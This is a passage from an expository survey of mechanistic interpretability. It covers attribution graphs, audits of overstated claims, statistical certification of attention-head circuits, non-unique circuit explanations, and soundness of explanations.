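Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a newer method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic had released the previous October. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. The researchers build it as follows:

1. They train a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has 30 million features, which are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept.
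2. For a given prompt, they copy the original model's attention patterns and add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement and the original.
3. They compute how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output, and discard the weak influences.
4. They group related features by hand, then suppress or inject those groups in the original model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

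For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin, as well as a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This evidence supports the claim that the model takes an intermediate step through Texas on this prompt, but not that it relies on that step alone.

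The best-known case is a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made it write a line ending in "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs and write that "our results are only claims about specific examples". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model hadn't planned the others or the transcoder had missed the plans. Across all tasks, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In the introduction, they go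 further and write that the model "routinely" reasons in several internal steps, but a selection of successful cases can't support a claim about frequency.

Much of what the graphs omit follows from the second step of the method. Because the attention patterns are copied, a graph doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. On a multiple-choice question with the answer B, the graph shows the model retrieving "B" from the correct option, but not how it recognised that option as correct. The error terms influence other parts of the graph but have no interpretation and no traceable causes, and on unusual prompts they can dominate the graph. The graphs also leave out inactive features, so they rarely explain why a model did not do something. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed the omission about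 attention by explaining attention patterns in terms of features and adding the results to the graphs.

The method can also understate how widely the model uses a mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after they discarded weak influences. They call the generalisation they detect a lower bound, because two features that look separate may belong to one mechanism. Their result is an under-approximation only if the features they matched play the same role on each prompt.

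### An audit of wording

In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues measured how often the wording of a claim goes beyond its evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers published between 2021 and 2026, and rated each claim's method and wording separately on a three-rung scale devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

| Rung | Question | Typical methods | Typical wording |
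|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do A and B occur together? | Training a classifier on activations, inspecting attention | "predicts", "correlates with" |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Ablation, patching, steering | "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | Necessity tests, uniqueness proofs | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

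The gap for a claim is the rung of its wording minus the rung of its method, or zero if the method is on the higher rung. One claim couldn't be scored. Of the other 185, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one rung and 23 a gap of two. So 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44–63%. Most one-rung gaps came from patching results described in terms such as "performs" or "the circuit". The average rate was highest in the 16 papers on circuit discovery, at 64%, and lowest in seven applied papers, at 35%. The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the gaps.

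"About half" is a rough figure. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the main annotations with human oversight. When seven language models rated the same claims using fixed instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, and their agreement about wording fell short of the standard that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Twelve claims had a gap only because of "the" or a conventional verb, and counting these as gap-free lowers the figure from 53.5% to 47.0%. The annotators also treated "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although the paper's own checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association.

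The audit also measured how a reader could interpret a sentence, not what its authors meant. Hedging a claim with "may" did not change its rung. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the findings are unreliable, and mention a paper with strongly worded claims whose results several groups have replicated.

Pearl's rungs only partly overlap with the four quantifiers. The audit counts "the circuit" as a gap between method and wording because the phrase implies uniqueness. But suppose researchers ablate some heads in GPT-2 small and conclude that "ablating these heads degrades performance in language models". Method and wording are both on the second rung, so the gap is zero, even though the conclusion generalises from one model to all language models. The audit may therefore miss overstatements about inputs and models while counting some conventional phrases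 as overstatements.

### From one model to others

Trott asks what would justify extending a result to models that nobody has examined. His starting point is that a researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 has sampled one model from a population, usually without defining the population or explaining why the model represents it. A list of heads can't generalise as it stands, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two models trained from different random starting weights have no reason to use head 6 for the same job. Trott proposes five respects in which circuits in different models could correspond:

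- function: some component does the same job
- development: the component appears at a similar stage of training
- position: it is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth
- relation: it connects to the same kinds of other components
- configuration: it occupies a similar region in the space of weights

He considers only the first strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same, but thinks that agreement on the others strengthens the case.

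Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads formed at a consistent stage of training, but their location was much less consistent. In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. In larger models, the heads formed slightly earlier and came to attend more strongly to the previous token. In the smallest model, the strongest head was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. On this evidence, "a previous-token head forms at about this stage" generalises across Pythia models better than "layer 3 contains a previous-token head". Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't establish that they play the same functional role.

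Even in this favourable case, the sample is small. If nine randomly chosen training runs all have some property, this shows with 95% confidence only that at least 72% of such runs have it, because 0.72⁹ is about 0.05. Conclusions about other architectures or training data need further argument, and Trott notes that publicly available models are not a representative sample of possible models.

A critic could reply that automated tools will soon find circuits directly in any new model, making generalisation unnecessary. Trott answers that researchers would still need a vocabulary to describe which models resemble each other and in what respect.

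In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) extended the rhyming result to many models, testing 23 open models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added a multiple of the difference at the end of a new first line. This usually changed the rhyme at the end of the second line and words leading up to it. Steering a Gemma 2 model towards words like "light" changed its line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

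They also tested for planning without steering the model while it wrote. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the last word of each, and asked the model to finish them without seeing the first line. In every model, the new ending matched the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words had been leading towards that rhyme.

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning of this kind is "a universal mechanism". Their evidence is a set of existence claims, one for each tested model. For steering, they tried every layer and more than one position in the text, then kept the combination with the largest intended effect. The general claim therefore has the form "for every model there exists an intervention that redirects the plan". No single experiment can settle this claim, because a success covers only one model and a failure doesn't rule out that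 another intervention might have worked.

### Claims of absence

"Nothing in this network does X" is a universal claim. It means that no component or combination of components does X on any input, but it often rests on an unsuccessful search for an example.

A search that finds nothing proves that a network doesn't do X only if the search would always find X when the network does it. Concluding "no X" is then sound, just as a verifier is sound if it never certifies a program that has a bug. Few interpretability methods have this guarantee. An exhaustive check can also prove absence, as with the outputs of the modular addition network, and so can the architecture. For example, the outputs of GPT-2's last MLP at earlier positions can't affect the prediction at the final position.

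Without a guarantee, a failed search is evidence whose strength depends on how often the method finds what is there. Suppose the probability that a mechanism exists is p before the search, and the method detects an existing mechanism with probability d and never raises a false alarm. After an unsuccessful search, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If p is 10%, the probability falls only to 7.7% when d is 25%, but to 0.6% when d is 95%. Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own method, without giving numbers. They write that finding no problem in a model with their graphs would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because they could easily have missed the problem.

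The same paper contains both a careful and a less careful claim of absence. In one case, the model made up a value for a cosine it had no means of calculating. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues added that their method was too incomplete to rule one out. In another case, a prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. The graph contained features for the separate letters, and they concluded that the model did not understand the whole word until it had written it. This conclusion has some independent support, because the model sometimes misspelled the end of the word, as it might if it were assembling the letters separately. But this graph is incomplete in the same way as the first, so it can't rule out a representation of the whole word.

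*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) replicated the planning result on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Six residual-stream methods failed to detect the planning, and only a cross-layer transcoder revealed it. A researcher who had used only those six methods might have wrongly concluded that the models don't plan.

Jacopin then concludes that cross-layer transcoders are necessary for seeing this kind of planning. Six failures can't establish that universal claim either. Maar and colleagues had already redirected rhymes in models from the same two families by adding a vector to the residual stream. The two results may still be compatible, because Maar and colleagues mostly steered towards a family of rhyming words instead of a particular word, and changing a plan is different from detecting one.

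### One case against "never"

One well-supported existence claim is enough to refute the claim that models never do something. The "rabbit" couplet is a counterexample to the claim that language models always improvise a rhyme when they reach the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find improvisation, which was reasonable because language models learn to predict one token at a time. The couplet would remain a counterexample even if the model improvised the rhymes in all its other poems.

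The evidence for the counterexample is that the features for "rabbit" were active in an ordinary run of the model and that suppressing them changed how the line ended. Together, these results suggest that the model was using a plan it had formed itself. A further experiment injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. This shows that the model can follow an injected plan, but it is weaker evidence that the model forms such plans itself.

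A counterexample refutes only the claims it contradicts. Maar and colleagues discuss an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system which takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Planning a rhyme contradicts the broader claim that models never prepare for a word before they reach it, but it doesn't contradict this argument, because choosing a target word and writing towards it may need only simple heuristics.

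## What experiments can certify about a circuit

One poem can refute a claim that something never happens, but most claims about circuits involve a rate. For example, "These three heads carry the answer on more than 90% of prompts" covers every prompt of a certain kind, and a researcher can test only some of them. In their study, He and colleagues worked out which claims a finite experiment can establish and how many interventions that takes.

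### The price of a claim

A certificate here is a rule for when to stop experimenting and assert a claim. It has level α if the probability of ever asserting a false claim is at most α, whatever the network is like and however often the researcher checks the results. The usual choice is α = 0.05.

The claims concern a set S of attention heads. In each trial, the researcher draws two IOI prompts with different names as their correct answers. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, but replaces the outputs of the heads in S at the last token with their outputs on the second. The trial succeeds if the model now gives the second prompt's answer a higher probability than the first's. S is sufficient if μ, the share of prompt pairs for which the trial succeeds, exceeds a threshold τ, usually 0.9.

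He and colleagues proved that one can certify a claim only if a quantity D* is greater than zero. Any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually then needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

interventions, where log is the natural logarithm. D* is the information distance from the network's actual mechanism to the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false:

D* = max_w min_θ′ Σ_a w_a · KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a).

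Here θ is the actual mechanism, and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms under which the claim is false. The index a runs over the available interventions, w_a is the share of trials spent on intervention a, and P_θ^a is the distribution of its outcomes under θ. The KL divergence measures how much evidence against θ′ one trial provides on average. D* is therefore the average evidence per trial against the θ′ that is hardest to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials optimally.

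For the claim that one given set is sufficient, the formula reduces to

D* = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)).

Suppose the heads succeed on 95% of pairs and the threshold is 90%. The first term is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.9) ≈ 0.0514 and the second is 0.05 × log(0.05/0.1) ≈ −0.0347, so D* ≈ 0.0167. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) ≈ 3.00, and the minimum is 3.00/0.0167, or about 180 interventions. The number rises steeply as the true rate approaches the threshold:

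| True success rate | D* | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0167 | 180 |
| 0.91 | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
| 0.901 | 0.0000056 | 540,000 |

A gap one tenth as wide takes about a hundred times as many interventions. The same pattern appears in real audits. In a 3-billion-parameter model, a set of heads that succeeded on about 98.3% of pairs needed 100 interventions, and the minimum was about 53. In a smaller model, a set that succeeded on about 90.7% needed 14,093, and the minimum was roughly 11,000.

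The number of interventions needed to certify a claim depends on this gap, not on how far the claimed number of heads exceeds the number needed. Suppose the best pair of heads in a model succeeds 90.1% of the time and the best three succeed 99% of the time. Certifying that at most three heads suffice is then quick, but certifying that at most two suffice takes about half a million interventions, even though both claims are true. Claims like the second account for most of the total. Across 1,199 true claims about a small language model, the 1% that needed the most interventions accounted for 54% of the summed minimum.

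D* can also be exactly zero. He and colleagues constructed two networks, one with loops and one without, whose outputs depend on the input in the same way after a fixed delay. An experiment that only sets the input and reads that output can never certify a claim that is true of one network and false of the other. Recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials.

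### One witness or every smaller set

"The circuit has three heads" combines two claims. "At most three heads suffice" is an existence claim, which one sufficient set of three establishes. "No smaller set suffices" is a universal claim about all single heads and all pairs. The minimum work needed to establish the first is the work of checking the sufficient set that is easiest to check, while the minimum for the second is the total work of ruling out every smaller set.

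He and colleagues certified both kinds of claim in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on IOI, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. These are four of the 16 combinations of model and task, all with τ = 0.9:

| Model and task | Certified size | Interventions for the upper bound | To exclude all single heads | To exclude all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
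| Qwen2.5 1.5B, capitals | 2 | 132 | 800 | Not needed |
| Qwen2.5 3B, capitals | 3 | 100 | 1,152 | 331,456 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 3 | 160 | 672 | 112,560 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IOI | 3 to 5 | 532 | 672 | 112,560 |

Excluding all single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and excluding all pairs took between 100,000 and about 330,000. Each set took as few interventions as possible. The two smaller Qwen models have 336 heads and 56,280 pairs of heads, so the last two rows correspond to exactly two interventions for each head and each pair. Two failures are enough to dismiss a set because one that succeeds at least 90% of the time has at most a 1% chance of failing twice in a row.

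Testing thousands of sets usually requires stricter evidence for each one, but ruling them all out does not. If the claim "no pair suffices" is false, at least one pair suffices, and the researcher must wrongly dismiss that pair to make the claim. The probability of that is at most α, however many other pairs there are.

The number of interventions still grows with the number of sets. The smaller Qwen models have about 6.3 million sets of three heads, so excluding all of them would take at least 12.5 million interventions. This is why the last row gives a range. He et al. certified all 118 exclusion claims they tested, but the upper and lower bounds met in only six of the 16 combinations.

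For the upper bounds, there were up to 10²⁶ possible sets of heads, too many to test, so a search proposed a few candidates. Only trials run after a candidate was proposed counted as evidence for it. The first candidate needs evidence twice as strong as if it were the only one, the second six times as strong, and the third 12 times as strong. The number of trials needed depends on the logarithm of that strength, so a factor of 12 adds only about 2.5 to the 3.0 in the numerator.

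Before the live trials, He and colleagues registered each claim and how many interventions they expected its certification to take. They then certified 220 of the 223 upper-bound claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of them. These counts exclude the search and the pilot runs, which took 8 million interventions, compared with 340,000 for the certificates.

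Researchers usually measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and treat the result as the true rate. He and colleagues tested this practice on GPT-2 small and five models of the same design, using claims that were false by half a percentage point. It led to accepting these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Chance alone explains an error rate of this size, since a circuit with a true rate of 89.5% succeeds on more than 90 of 100 prompts nearly 40% of the time. In 3,600 audits, no certificate contained any of these false claims.

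The heads in S suffice only in a narrow sense, because every head outside S keeps running. This is why GPT-2 small needs only three heads by this test, compared with the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. By the time the researcher copies the outputs of S from the second prompt, other heads have already detected the repeated name in that prompt. The certificate therefore covers the heads that deliver the answer at the last token, but not the whole process that finds it.

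Circuit size also varies between models that do a task equally well. Three Qwen models recall capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models need exactly three. Ten training runs of Pythia-160m, which differ only in their random seeds, reached 91–99% accuracy on IOI. Two runs need one head, four need two heads, and three need three heads. In the tenth, no pair suffices, and the smallest set the search found has five heads. A certificate for one trained model doesn't carry over to another, even when only the random seed differs.

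### From an average to every prompt

All these certificates concern a success rate over randomly drawn prompts. With τ = 0.9, a certified set of heads may still fail on almost a tenth of them. A stricter threshold reduces that share but can't bring it to zero. If a circuit's true failure rate is f, the probability that it passes n random prompts without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops below 5% only when f exceeds about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 prompts without a failure, a researcher can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. In a domain of 100 million sentences, that rate would mean 30,000 failures.

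The rule of three is a special case of He and colleagues' bound. For a circuit that never fails, μ = 1 and D* = log(1/τ), which is close to 1 − τ when τ is near 1. Certifying a failure rate below 0.0003 therefore takes about 3/0.0003 = 10,000 trials. Certifying that the circuit never fails would require τ = 1, which makes D* zero, so no number of random trials can certify a "for every prompt" claim, even when it is true. A guarantee over every input in a region, such as the one Hadad and colleagues seek, requires an exhaustive check or a proof.

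Rare failures matter most when they are large. Besides the IOI circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested two others in the same way, each on a million pairs of prompts and substitute activations. One completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later year. The other predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. The table gives the KL divergence between each circuit's output and the model's:

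| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The worst cases for the three circuits differ in kind as well as in size. For the later-year circuit, they combine a very late year such as 94, which leaves few correct answers, with substitute activations from a sentence about the year 01, which allows almost any answer. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the model's. The Python circuit's failures look more like the result of a missing component. Seven of its ten worst cases used substitute activations from the same function, which had a parameter called `file`, and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though that word did not appear in the actual prompt.

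A sample can bound a percentile, though it can't reveal the true maximum. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many independent samples this takes. The largest of 59 gaps is above the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence, because the probability that all 59 fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The sixth-largest of 1,049 gaps bounds the 99th percentile at the same confidence. For the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence, their method needs 31,236 samples. Their own million pairs contain much less information than a million independent samples would, because each prompt appears in 1,000 pairs. They suggest treating the pairs as only 1,000 independent samples, which underestimates the information they contain.

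Agreement on a single prompt provides even less information about the circuit as a whole. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares this to two curves that happen to cross at one point. Adding connections to the circuit can worsen the match at that point while bringing the curves closer everywhere else, so scores on one prompt can rise and fall erratically as the circuit grows.

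The choice of prompts also matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took circuits found on one variant of a task and measured their faithfulness on the others, on a scale where the fully ablated model scores 0 and the whole model scores 1. A circuit's failure to transfer is evidence about the model only if the circuit was faithful on the variant that produced it, and some were not. Of 59 circuits that EAP found containing 5% of the model's connections, 17 scored below 0.3 on their original variant, and four did no better than the fully ablated model.

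### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A certificate requires positive evidence for a claim. Most hypothesis tests instead assume a claim and look for evidence against it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, took this approach to three properties that an ideal circuit would have:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit outscores the model about half the time, with a tolerance of ten percentage points either way.
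- Independence: after the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains are statistically unrelated to the scores of the intact model.
- Minimality: removing any connection changes the circuit's score more than removing a connection that does nothing.

The third test needs examples of connections that do nothing. Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, assumed these were irrelevant, and measured the effect of removing connections from them. For the IOI and later-year circuits, they compared each connection with 10,000 such examples.

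Researchers applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit in each was known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

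Failing one of these tests is stronger evidence against the ideal property than passing is for it. Each test starts by assuming that the circuit has the property, so a defective circuit can pass because the sample was too small to expose the defect. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens for equivalence and independence. A pass therefore doesn't certify that the circuit has the property. In the equivalence test, errors in opposite directions can also cancel, as they do in an average.

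Two easier tests compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and later-year circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the later-year circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

Strangely, in the removal tests for both circuits, replacing the whole model's activations with those from a matched prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead, so it probably has more to do with the matched prompts than with the circuits. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

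*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a confidence interval for any circuit score between 0 and 1 that stays valid however often the researcher checks the results. With an ordinary 95% interval, a researcher who checks after 100, 500 and 1,000 trials and stops at a favourable moment will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Asiaee's method also lets the researcher test suspected failures more often, then reweights the results so that they still estimate the original average. This helps to find failures but can slow certification. In one test of a high-scoring simplified network, it raised the number of trials from 64 to 131.

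Asiaee tested IOI circuits with 3 to 13 heads by copying their normal activations into a run on a corrupted prompt. The circuits' average recovery of the lost logit difference ranged from 95.9% to 97.2%. Certifying an average above 90% took 102 trials for the 13-head circuit and 110 for the 3-head circuit. Asiaee capped scores at 100%, so prompts on which a circuit overshoots the normal logit difference count as perfect.

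These guarantees also depend on which interventions the researcher samples. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, Asiaee merged 512 neurons into 256 and swapped activations between images to see whether the original and merged networks still agreed. They agreed 98.4% of the time when each of the 256 units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. A narrow interval around either number doesn't show which test is right.

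### "A circuit" and "the circuit"

Asiaee certified circuits of several sizes for the same task. Each can be called "a circuit" for that task, but calling one of them "the circuit" requires further evidence that nothing else passes the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for that evidence in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each of these 85 as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the activations. They found an average of about 536 labellings per subnetwork, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

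Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't produce a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues tried two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and found 159 places where one or the other matched the network perfectly under interventions. In another experiment, with other logic gates, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

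They point out that these are toy networks and that large language models may behave differently, though they think anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should explain why. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem to persist. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some circuits with few connections in common must produce nearly the same result. If the model's top answer scores well above the alternatives, such small differences don't change the answer.

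Some of the ambiguity arises because the criteria for a circuit are too weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the model outputs A OR B. Either component alone reproduces the model's output, so even the smallest circuit isn't unique. If the circuit must also match the model whenever a single component is set to 0 or 1, only the circuit with both components passes. When A is set to 0, the model still copies the input through B, but the circuit containing only A always outputs 0. When A is set to 1, the model always outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B still copies the input.

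Evidence on whether circuits in real language models are unique is mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. He et al. found cases with no alternative of the same size. In each of the five models they compared with GPT-2 small, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads was sufficient for IOI. Researchers can therefore be justified in writing "the smallest sufficient set" if they have fixed the test and the threshold.

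Researchers rarely use the same test, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much that matters. The study searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. The combinations differed in search method, ablation method, substitute prompts, measure of success, size threshold, prompt wording and random sample. Of these, 7,561, just under half, produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how widely it is spread. The statements were modelled on the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

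Two randomly chosen combinations of settings gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour is located in many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it is located in a few components, mainly in late layers. The typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Using a single measure of success, the most influential setting, lowered the disagreement rate only to 59.4%.

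Much of the disagreement is about size. Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes and compared the statements they produced:

| Pairs compared | Discovered circuits disagree | Random circuits disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Pairs of equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Pairs of equal size, location only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every head and MLP in the model, so all such circuits produce the same statement. This artefact makes the discovered circuits look worse than random ones in the first row. When the circuits compared are of equal size, the discovered ones are clearly more stable than chance, although more than a quarter of the pairs still give different locations.

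One reply is that different circuits may be interchangeable parts of the same mechanism, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues from circuits found on varied inputs for a fixed task. Mahale tested this by checking whether two circuits got the same prompts right and wrong, and found that they agreed hardly more often than their accuracy alone would predict. But a third of his circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, increasing with size. Circuits that are close to guessing will disagree on individual prompts even if the model has one mechanism. The largest circuits are a better test, and they also made their errors on different prompts from one another. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the IOI circuit rarely reproduces the model's own mistakes.

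The 73.2% depends on the mix of circuits that survived. One of the four measures of success supplied 52% of them, because the other three usually selected no circuit. Mahale's study also covers only one model and one task. He has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m but had not done so when he published. He doesn't predict whether larger models would give more or less stable statements.

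## What a sound explanation would guarantee

Different circuits for the same task can all match a model well on average. To rely on an explanation, we need a stronger guarantee that the model never does anything the explanation rules out. This is the soundness property from program analysis, applied to explanations.

### Allowed outputs

Let N(x) be the network's output on input x, and let E(x) be the set of outputs that an explanation allows for x. The explanation is sound on a domain D if

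N(x) ∈ E(x) for every x in D.

For example, suppose the output on an IOI prompt is the token with the highest logit. The explanation "the model outputs the name that appears once" allows only one output per prompt, so it is unsound for GPT-2 small, which gets a few prompts wrong. "The model outputs one of the two names in the prompt" allows two outputs, so those errors would not make it unsound, but a single prompt on which the highest-logit token was "the" or "him" would.

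A list of heads is not yet an explanation in this sense, because it neither allows nor excludes any output. It can become one if we let E(x) contain every output within a tolerance δ of the circuit's output. Soundness then means that g(x) ≤ δ for every prompt x, which is the "for every prompt" reading of a circuit claim. The largest divergence uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found was 14.64, so the IOI circuit is unsound at every tolerance below that if the substitute activations can come from any prompt in their test.

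A sound explanation transfers guarantees to the network. Let B be a set of bad outputs:

1. The explanation is sound, so N(x) is in E(x) for every x in D.
2. Suppose that E(x) contains no member of B for any x in D.
3. Then N(x) is not in B for any x in D.

Step 2 concerns only the explanation, so one can check it without running the network. This is useful if the explanation is much simpler than the network. The guarantee does not extend to inputs outside D.

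If a sound explanation allows "John" on some prompt, the model may still never answer "John". A network that gives one output per input can produce at most one of the outputs that an explanation allows for a given prompt. Proving that the network does give a bad output requires an under-approximating explanation, which lists only outputs that occur. For a single input, such an explanation must either give the network's exact output or list nothing, much as defensive analysis returns an empty set when it can't establish an answer.

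### "Any output is possible" and the lookup table

Like "anything may happen" for a program, "any output is possible" is sound for every network but useless, because step 2 always fails.

A full lookup table has the opposite defect. For the network that adds modulo 113, the table lists the network's answer for each of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. It allows exactly the outputs that occur, so it is both sound and complete about the network's behaviour. But it contains no information about how the network computes those answers, so a clock network and a pizza network that both add correctly have the same table.

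Soundness about behaviour and soundness about internal steps are therefore separate demands, and an explanation can meet either one without the other. Consider the two-neuron network from earlier, y = relu(x) + relu(−x). The explanation "The network squares x and takes the square root" gives the right output for every x, but neither neuron computes a square. The explanation "Each neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1" is true when x lies between −1 and 1, but it only implies that y lies between 0 and 2.

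Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar distinction. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's activations at each layer. Testing explanatory faithfulness requires a way to compare the explanation's symbols with the model's numerical activations.

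### Four axioms

Palumbo and colleagues took their method of comparison from abstract interpretation. They treat an explanation as a program h with as many steps as the network t. After each step i, an abstraction function α_i turns the network's activations into symbols, and a concretization function γ_i turns symbols back into activations. These functions work on one state at a time, whereas those in program analysis work on sets of states.

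Write t_i and h_i for step i of the network and of the explanation, T_i and H_i for their first i steps run in sequence, and R_i for the rest of the network after step i. For inputs x drawn from a chosen distribution, each of the following must hold at every step with probability at least 1 − ε:

| Axiom | Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | α_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(α_0(x)) | Running the explanation from the start gives the right symbols |
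| 2. Component equivalence | α_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(α_{i−1}(T_{i−1}(x))) | One step of the explanation gives the right symbols when the previous ones come from the network |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | t(x) = R_i(γ_i(H_i(α_0(x)))) | Replacing the network's first i steps leaves its output unchanged |
| 4. Component replaceability | t(x) = R_i(γ_i(h_i(α_{i−1}(T_{i−1}(x))))) | Replacing only step i leaves its output unchanged |

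The first two axioms compare internal states, and the last two compare outputs.

Despite their origin, the axioms do not amount to soundness in the program-analysis sense, because they require agreement with probability 1 − ε rather than inclusion on every input. Axiom 2 has the form of the completeness condition from abstract interpretation, α(f(S)) = f♯(α(S)), but it applies to single states and may occasionally fail. An explanation with ε = 0.01 can be wrong about every dangerous input if such inputs make up no more than 1% of the distribution. A sound explanation can also fail the axioms on every input. For example, if α rounds y to the nearest tenth, an explanation that always answers "between 0 and 2" never matches α's output, even if y is always in that range.

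### A network that checks formulas

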